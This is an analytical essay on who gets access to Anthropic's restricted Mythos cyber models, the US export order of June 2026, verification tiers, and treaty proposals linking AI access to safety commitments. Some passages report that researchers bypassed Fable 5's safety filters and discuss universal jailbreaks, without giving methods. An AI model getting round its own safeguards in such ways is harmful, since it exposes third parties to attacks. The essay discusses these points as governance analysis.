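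The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists 14 new countries, citing a person familiar with the plans: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also to get access. India was the only member of the Group of 77 on the list. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported fewer than ten Indian recipients across government and business, whose names were not disclosed.

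Anthropic's measure of 100 million people favours public systems in large countries and companies that supply the whole world. Ghana's national systems would not meet it, however badly an attack might hurt Ghanaians. But the measure cannot explain why Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria were missing from the newspaper's list, since each has more than 100 million people. It is unclear whether organisations there applied or whether the list was complete.

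Anthropic, a private company, was now making decisions that affected countries' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies, which help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion, but no foreign government had a vote in the decision.

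### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

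The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that such weaknesses are probably unavoidable at present, but argues that this one was narrow and gave access to nothing dangerous. It says that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model. It also says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet those criteria.

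Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from foreigners. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The company also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the repair.

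The order placed a safety condition on Anthropic, and foreign users could do nothing to satisfy it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped the company would fix the safety issue so that the control could end, according to InfoQ (2026). Many objectors would accept a safety condition on a developer, but the government tied this one to nationality, which has little to do with the danger. An American criminal could have used the weakness as easily as a Kenyan one, yet Americans would have kept the model throughout if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

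The government may have had no better tool available. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the president's order on frontier models earlier that month had ruled out mandatory licences, and that critics saw the export control as licensing under another name. The government can impose an export control quickly, but such a control necessarily distinguishes between Americans and foreigners.

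The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two models no longer needed export licences, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. The government could fairly say that its order had produced a safer product within three weeks.

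### Critics of the order

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order of 12 June with that episode. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everybody else, and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. Kerry thinks the order likewise treated allies as adversaries and undermined the Trump administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad.

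He wants Congress to create a proper system for reviewing powerful models, and the United States to include trusted partners in safety reviews. He objects to who the order excluded and how suddenly, not to safety rules themselves. Foreign diplomats had already told him they were frustrated that Project Glasswing began with only American participants.

Chatham House, a British think tank, adds that cutting off foreign testers weakens the shared evidence about AI risks, because the order covered safety institutes in allied countries. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on certain models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians in France and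 the Netherlands called for "AI sovereignty", so developing countries are not alone in using the language of self-determination.

These critics are mostly concerned with alliances and markets, and Kerry's remedy would do little for Malawi, which is not in the G7 and has no AI safety institute. But their argument about unpredictability applies more strongly to poor countries. A German bank that loses its AI supplier can probably pay for another within days, while a small ministry that has built a service around one model may lack the money and staff to switch.

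### India's response

*Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that India's central bank had told banks to assess the threat from Mythos by 30 June. The order came during that assessment. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the few Indian organisations with access to that older model should have been able to keep using it, but they could not move to the new one. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports proposals for a $5 billion annual fund to build Indian AI.

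In Washington on 25 June, S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, sought assurances that access to US AI technology would not be cut off abruptly. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that US officials promised consistent access for trusted partners. The next day, they cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations only.

Krishnan said in early July that India was still seeking Mythos 5 but could not wait for it. His ministry was testing critical code with other models that he called "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". That figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which flaws the other models miss. If they miss mostly minor ones, India has lost little, but the flaws that take the most skill to find are the ones an attacker with a better model would use.

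Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, writes that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), contradicts this, since it removed the licence requirement for both models. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government over foreign ones. Foreign access was now Anthropic's decision, though it depended partly on the government's agreement. An Indian bank still could not use Mythos 5, and it no longer had a published rule to challenge.

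Some Indian commentators asked for better conditions on access rather than their removal. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least for a transparent framework for trusted partners. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" with the United States that would provide models under defined security conditions, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). Both wanted conditions that India could know in advance and rely on. They also wanted India to be among the favoured countries, which would leave the restrictions on countries such as Bangladesh or Kenya unchanged.

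India was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 13 July, a week after the Geneva meeting on AI governance, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the Indian government later got direct access.

### Access from August to December

Anthropic then offered some of the model's work without direct access to the model. From 21 August, customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who cannot give the model instructions has much less chance of using it for attacks. This partly solves the defenders' problem, because an Indian bank on the plan could check software that no American partner would ever look at. Customers also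 get AI's benefits without control over the technology, and paragraph 2 of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution promotes only access to those benefits.

On 6 October Anthropic opened direct access to organisations and individuals that pass its checks. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels, which now include the latest version, Mythos 5.2.

| Level | Permitted work | Main requirements | User limit | Target for a decision |
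|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks; assessing and confirming flaws | Identity check; login with more than one proof of identity; access keys replaced weekly | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Stronger logins; background checks; company-controlled devices; evidence of skill, such as certificates or published research | 75 | Two weeks |
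| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | 25 | None |

Foreign organisations can read these safety conditions and try to meet them. The published criteria do not mention alliances or nationality, but an applicant needs a paid Claude plan, so it must be somewhere Anthropic does business. A hospital in Lagos with one competent IT manager could probably qualify for the lowest level. From 15 December it would need logins that resist fake sign-in pages, which cost a little more but are within reach of many small organisations.

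The middle level depends more on capacity. A company that wants to test its own systems must show evidence of a security programme, such as an international certificate or a year of paying outsiders who report flaws. A government team can instead qualify with certified testers, published work or an earlier test report. These requirements make sense because an unskilled team can damage the systems it tests, but they are easiest to meet where the security industry is already strong.

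The US government still has a role in granting Specialized Access, the top level. India's payments corporation could use Defense Access to examine flaws in UPI, but a full test attack on the system that moves money between Indian banks would seem to need Specialized Access. The US government would then take part in deciding whether India may test its own payment network with the best available tool, and the corporation would have to describe the test in its application. A government that worries about American intelligence agencies might prefer a weaker model.

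Price matters less than it did. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it set prices of $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, to apply after a free period. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40, a fall of 68 per cent. The data problem has eased only for other models. Anthropic can now process requests inside India for three of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*.

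### Evidence of the hazard

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's caution comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. It judged in April that Mythos Preview could carry out sophisticated attacks that would take professionals days of work, the Financial Times reports. In May, however, the institute wrote that it was unclear whether the model was an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. This affects how much restricting access can achieve. If the model was an isolated jump, rivals might take a long time to catch up, and a small group of defenders could use that time. If progress has sped up generally, the defenders' head start is short, and a country that waits for access misses much of it.

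By early June OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which the Financial Times describes as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, and had given it to a larger group of trusted partners. Security experts expected other frontier models to follow soon. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that later in June OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the US government had approved. A country without Mythos therefore could not count on immediate access to the newest American alternative.

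Tests of hacking ability show what an attacker with free use of a model could do. They are much weaker evidence of the risk from a verified bank that uses a model on Anthropic's servers. The bank never holds the model's weights, so nobody can steal them from it. Someone could steal the bank's login, but changing its keys weekly reduces that danger. Anthropic also normally keeps 30 days of records and can cut off the bank's access.

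The weakness in Fable 5 is evidence of a different danger, that users may bypass a public model's safeguards. In one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually.

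A universal jailbreak could harm third parties in any country, whoever discovered it. The researchers who found the weakness in Fable 5 worked for a large American company, and the technique did not depend on where the user was. The episode supports strict testing of a developer's safeguards before release, but it gives no particular reason to suspect users in developing countries.

The level of ability that seems to call for restriction also changes quickly. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent. A restriction without a review date can stay in place after the restricted model has lost the advantage that justified it.

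### Rich and poor, or partners and everyone else

In April, access depended mostly on being American. Neither Germany's central bank nor India's had access, and the British testing institute was the only foreign organisation known to have it. The order of 12 June distinguished between Americans and foreigners more strictly, treating a Swiss engineer the same as a Malawian one.

Partnership with the United States predicts which countries were added in the June expansion better than wealth does. Twelve of the 14 newly named countries are American treaty allies or, in New Zealand's case, a close intelligence partner. The exceptions are Switzerland, which is neutral, and India, which is much poorer than the rest. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich and work closely with Washington, but neither was on the list. Since most American allies are rich, a rule based on alliances still excludes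 nearly all poor countries, even if nobody intended it.

Bargaining power seems to have mattered too. EU officials flew to San Francisco to discuss joining. India's ministry and its software industry association both held meetings to ask for access, and India is Anthropic's second-largest market by use, according to industry estimates cited by Gupta. A country with a small market and without a substantial technology ministry has little chance of getting such meetings. The criteria published in October are an improvement for such countries, because an organisation can apply without its government lobbying for it.

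The recorded reactions come mainly from India, Europe and North America. In South-East Asia, Thailand's cybersecurity agency reported the wider access in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice for defenders rather than a diplomatic statement. Few reactions from African or Latin American governments are public, which is weak evidence that they were content. At the UN three months after the order, Pakistan warned about gatekeeping and Nigeria refused to surrender to "paranoia", but neither country mentioned Anthropic's models in those remarks, so a link to them would be an analyst's inference.

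## Proposals to exchange access for safety commitments

In the summer of 2026, an Indian bank that wanted Mythos 5 had no published rule to meet and nobody to appeal to. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would set written terms for access. A country that regulated AI to an agreed standard could buy the technology, and members would refuse it to countries that did not. None of these agreements exists yet, but the proposals specify who would judge whether a country met the standard and what would happen if it did not.

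### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the organisation's standard and the ability to enforce them reliably. One version of the standard would require licences for companies that train large models, for the models themselves (with a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training), and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Certification would therefore depend on both safety and capacity, because a country with adequate laws but no inspectors to enforce them would fail.

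Members would enforce the standard through trade. They would ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. States often lack the political will to punish one another, so this requirement is meant to make punishment the default, which a member would have to make an effort to prevent.

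Trager and colleagues note that safety certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for a country to receive AI exports, because governments also restrict these exports for other reasons. Kenya, for example, could meet every safety requirement and still fail a foreign-policy test like the one in the US chip rule of January 2025.

A group of like-minded states could found the organisation. Leading AI states might have reserved seats on its board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Other states would have a say, and quotas could spread staff posts across regions. A leading state could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, to protect industrial secrets. Malawi would then have to take the standard on trust, which is close to what Pakistan's delegate objected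 to in Geneva.

The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The paper reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. That is good evidence that pressure gets laws passed, though the paper acknowledges that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

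Countries can take years to satisfy the Task Force's examiners. Nigeria and South Africa were on its "grey list" for 32 months, from February 2023 to October 2025. Grey-listing brings closer scrutiny but not a trade ban, whereas a country that took 32 months to pass an AI certification would miss several generations of models.

### Malawi applies for certification

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants a frontier model that is available only to certified countries. Malawi is a low-income country, and we can assume it has no company training large models and no data centre with 1,000 AI chips.

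Malawi's parliament would first have to pass a law licensing activities that nobody in the country carries out. This would be fairly cheap, because the organisation would lend experts and could supply a model text. Malawi would then need someone to check companies. Trager and colleagues recognise that many poorer states could not set up a full regulator, so they propose that the organisation monitor companies for any government that asks. In Malawi, this would mostly mean confirming that nobody had built a large data centre.

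The service would not cover punishment, so if an inspector found an unlicensed data centre outside Lilongwe, Malawian officials and courts would have to act. The examiners would want evidence that they could do so promptly.

The trade bans might be the most expensive part. If China stayed outside the scheme, Malawi would have to give up Chinese AI products, including cheap ones, to qualify for American models it might not be able to afford. Its customs service would also have to work out which phones, machines and software contained AI from uncertified countries.

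A country that fails an assessment could still qualify later with outside help. After auditors found serious problems with aviation safety in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. Somebody would have to pay for similar help with AI, and the ministry would go without its model in the meantime.

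If Malawi never applied for certification, its software companies could suffer as well as its ministries. One passage of the proposal requires every country in a product's supply chain to be certified, while another requires only that the AI was trained in a certified country. The first wording would shut out a Lilongwe firm that built an app on an American model, but the second would not.

The proposal's case for requiring some rules in every country is that developers might otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. This is a reasonable argument for controlling bulk sales of chips and copies of a model's weights. It is much weaker for placing conditions on a ministry that only uses a model on the developer's own servers, as verified customers use Mythos.

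The difference between supplying Malawi through a monitored service and refusing it altogether could matter legally. World Trade Organization panels ask whether a government could have met its aim with a measure that restricts trade less. Trager and colleagues expect their controls to pass that test if the controls reduce risk and follow internationally agreed standards. Monitored supply looks to me like the less restrictive measure.

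### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement that would offer poorer countries a better deal. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the agreement, mainly by controlling chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants the benefits to compensate members for the cost of the rules.

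The safety rules would cover only models that could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by giving serious help with biological weapons. Each government could decide for itself about systems that read X-rays or predict floods. The condition would therefore be much narrower than a ban on AI trade and more closely focused on hazards that cross borders.

Members would negotiate the standards and put them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that failed to meet the standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Poorer members could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in specifying the benefits and to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

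The United States and its democratic allies would still form the core, because they control the supply of chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If so, a country could be ineligible because of its form of government, however well it regulated AI. O'Keefe also argues that generous sharing would serve American security by giving countries an attractive alternative to Chinese programmes.

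### Benefits that the giver can take back

O'Keefe warns that a country might join an agreement, collect its benefits and leave. A country that received chips or a copy of a model could keep them after breaking the rules. Benefits therefore have to be hard to keep after a country leaves or breaks the rules, and remote access is the obvious candidate because the supplier can end it quickly.

For recipient countries, the problem with remote access is that the supplier can withdraw it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how a country might build public services around a foreign model and later be threatened with losing it unless the government changed some unrelated policy. The American order of 12 June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier's government can cut off foreigners' access, though it was not a threat of this kind.

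The same paper lists technological self-determination among the motives for sharing, and stresses freedom from "undue external influence or control". The authors think sharing could promote this by paying for local skills and computing power, but could undermine it if the giver forbade recipients to build competing models or required them to use one company's cloud.

Dennis and colleagues describe another way to abuse the exchange. A leading state could restrict a technology that other countries would have bought anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Those countries would be making concessions for access they would otherwise have had, so the benefit of an offer has to be judged against what the recipient could have bought if the agreement had never existed.

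Cheaper access would benefit many users. In early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens for an advanced model together cost about $18. Using that much every month would have taken about 9 per cent of average monthly income (GDP per person) in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen since, and each fall reduces the value of a subsidy to its recipient.

Other authors treat benefits mainly as a way to get states to sign agreements. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the US government could use money or monitored access to private models to win international agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise lists shared resources as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of AI. The giver may have little reason to keep providing these benefits once a state has signed, so a poor country would do well to ask for them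 in advance. A donor can stop future contributions to a common fund, but it cannot easily recover money that a ministry has already spent on training.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Their proposal combines redistribution, technology transfer and capacity-building with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also set out "prerequisites for readiness" among what they call Global Majority states (roughly, developing countries). An exporting government could make such a list a condition of access, as it could with the IMF's index. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) relies more on help. It recommends "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, and AI development funds run through the UN,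 the World Bank and regional banks.

### Treaties for frontier AI

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes two institutions. An international AI agency would write safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that failed could be reassessed once it had improved.

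The restriction would cover very few products. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips, so a hospital's ordinary computers would not be affected. The standards would come from cooperation among national AI safety institutes. Of the ten countries that first agreed to form a network of these institutes, only Singapore, which is rich, belonged to the Group of 77. Kenya joined the network later. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome.

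*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop frontier AI development everywhere, including in the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

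These limits would leave room for much local work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters to a billion tokens of Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, would therefore take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about half of one per cent of the amount that needs approval. A university could do it without telling anyone. But a health service that ran the finished model for millions of patients might need more than 16 chips, and would then have to accept inspectors however harmless the service was.

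The treaty's limits would apply far more equally than control over it would be shared. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical staff. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips and could face sanctions. If they tried to build superintelligence, they could also face action to disrupt their work. Scher and colleagues say that this division of power reflects geopolitical realities and that a small council can respond faster.

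| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who must pass | What a member gains | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International organisation with national regulators | Countries | Trade in AI with other members; inspectors and advice on request | Import bans; possibly no chips or models |
| O'Keefe | Members, with the US and its allies at the core | Members' regulation of frontier AI | A choice of model access, computing power, training or cash | No frontier chips or high-risk models, except on members' terms |
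| Belfield | AI agency, building on safety institutes | Countries, through checks on companies and data centres | The newest chips in bulk; help with skills and computing | No bulk purchases of the newest chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body under a US-China council | All parties, through monitoring of chips and research | Supervised use of AI chips; security | No AI chips; sanctions and possible disruption |

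### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe's title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN General Assembly. Belfield borrows the structure of the IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the treaty's. Trager and colleagues prefer the example of aviation, partly because inspections under the treaty cover only countries without nuclear weapons.

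The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but could keep their weapons in the meantime.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as a country keeps its promise not to acquire weapons. The parties also commit to facilitating the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how, taking into account the needs of developing areas, but the article does not require any particular company to sell reactors. China's later UN resolutions on peaceful uses borrow the article's language.

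Article III adds the safety condition. Suppliers may send nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards, meaning that IAEA inspectors can check that nobody diverts it to bombs. The country declares what it has, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, using the formula

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

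If a storage site starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.9 kg, the gap is 0.1 kg, which may be measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

### India's objection and its waiver

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it permanently divided the world into five countries that could keep nuclear weapons and a larger group that had to accept inspections. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

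In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it described as a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use these supplies only for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the Group tightened its main condition, requiring buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all their nuclear activities under inspection, not just the imported items. India refused, so it could buy very little.

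The suppliers were responding to a real breach of trust, but they wrote their rules outside the treaty, in a group with few developing-country members. India had some grounds to say that the sellers had set the terms without including buyers like itself.

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. It did not have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption but did not get one.

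The export ban and the offer to lift it brought inspectors into Indian reactors they had never been able to visit, which is a fair argument for conditions. But a smaller country would be right to point out that the rule was relaxed for a large market and a useful American partner. Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June 2026 may be a parallel, since India was the only member of the Group of 77 among the newly named countries.

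### Did inspections widen access?

Supporters of the nuclear system respond to the charge that it is unequal by arguing that inspections made civilian trade possible. A Canadian company can sell a reactor to a country it does not fully trust if inspectors will notice missing fuel. About 30 countries now run nuclear power stations, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. Belfield reports that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA and that, according to most assessments, it is very successful at promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations.

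I find this reply persuasive for countries such as South Korea, which could pay for reactors and staff them, but less so for poor countries. South Africa is still the only African country that produces nuclear power, more than half a century after Article IV promised consideration for the needs of developing areas. Inspections removed one reason to refuse to sell a country a reactor, but the country still needed money for the reactor and an electricity grid. O'Keefe accepts that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing programmes fell short of their aims. A poor country that joined an AI agreement for its benefits would therefore want the agreement to state how much it would receive and when.

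### Uranium, chips and models

The comparison with nuclear material works best for chips. They are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, so a registry could record who owns each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so detectors at a border cannot pick them up. But inspectors could visit a data centre and count the chips there.

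Some researchers want to build part of the inspection into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a buyer in a country where the risk of smuggling is high could use built-in hardware to prove that it was complying with its licence. A Malaysian company might gladly accept this if it could not get chips otherwise. Dennis and colleagues warn that such hardware could also limit how freely poorer countries use what they receive.

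Models are harder to account for. If someone copies a model's weights, the owner still has one file at the end of the year, so the formula for missing material gives zero even though a second copy exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the large size of frontier models may make copying easier to notice, but noticing it does not recover the copy. This is a good reason to guard weights closely and to give most countries access to models without giving them the weights.

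AI also changes faster than uranium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, their limit for a ban, would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. That is the bottom of the range that needs approval, so the model would soon need none. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. A developing country with few AI researchers could find limits on what those researchers may study harder to accept than limits on imports.

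Nuclear technology and AI differ most in what they are used for. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can check enrichment levels. The same general AI model may help both a nurse and a hacker. Developers can filter out dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but users sometimes get round the filters. When a supplier refuses a country a frontier model, most of what the country loses is ordinary civilian use.

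Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they would ban the same dangerous activity for everyone and leave current uses alone. But their proposed treaty would let existing models stay in service. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit. China could keep using it, but Nigeria could not lawfully train an equivalent model. The nuclear treaty's 1967 cut-off date had much the same effect, and India has objected to it on similar grounds.

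### Responses from developing countries

Proponents of these schemes mostly predict poorer countries' reactions rather than report them. Belfield expects critics to call a chips agreement arrogant and unfair, but the unhappy importers he names are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are rich. Government speeches at the UN addressed standards and export controls in general, not certification or Chips for Peace. Still, the Group of 77's complaint about standards that many countries cannot implement would apply to Trager's scheme if the promised help did not arrive.

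Some researchers who focus on developing countries do not reject the exchange outright. Chinasa Okolo and Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, who both write about AI in Africa, co-wrote the paper by Dennis and colleagues. It says that some sharing needs safeguards, but also that the nuclear treaty's restrictions have created "enduring inequalities". It calls for intended recipients to help design any scheme, and recommends starting with low-risk help that need not wait for a treaty, such as internet infrastructure and narrow systems for health or farming.

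Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, are more critical of the setting in which such schemes arise. They argue that Western states and companies dominate AI governance and often sideline other countries' priorities, and that unequal access to education, infrastructure and decision-making keeps those countries dependent. A certification body founded by like-minded rich states would start with the same imbalance, even if it later gave every country a vote.

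In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. He did not make either safety or access a condition for the other, and he did not discuss any of these proposals.

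## Access offered on other terms

A government that cannot or will not meet American conditions on AI can look elsewhere, and the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 gave more governments a reason to do so. China is setting up an international organisation that any state may join, and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. The United States offers chosen partners easier access to American technology through its own group, Pax Silica. Civil society groups from developing countries distrust the companies of both powers and want publicly funded computing instead.

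### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned of an AI "monopoly" and urged the delegates, many of them from developing countries, to write inclusive rules with China. China had sponsored UN resolution 78/311 a year earlier. Unlike a resolution, an organisation can have staff and a budget, and Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system.

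On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Eight more, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, had signed by the end of the month, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which lists all 37. Roughly 30 of them belong to the Group of 77, less than a quarter of its membership. Bangladesh, Egypt, India and Nigeria are not on the list.

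In November Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that the organisation had 38 founding members, that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and that China was still working to get the organisation running. The Russian state news service Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November.

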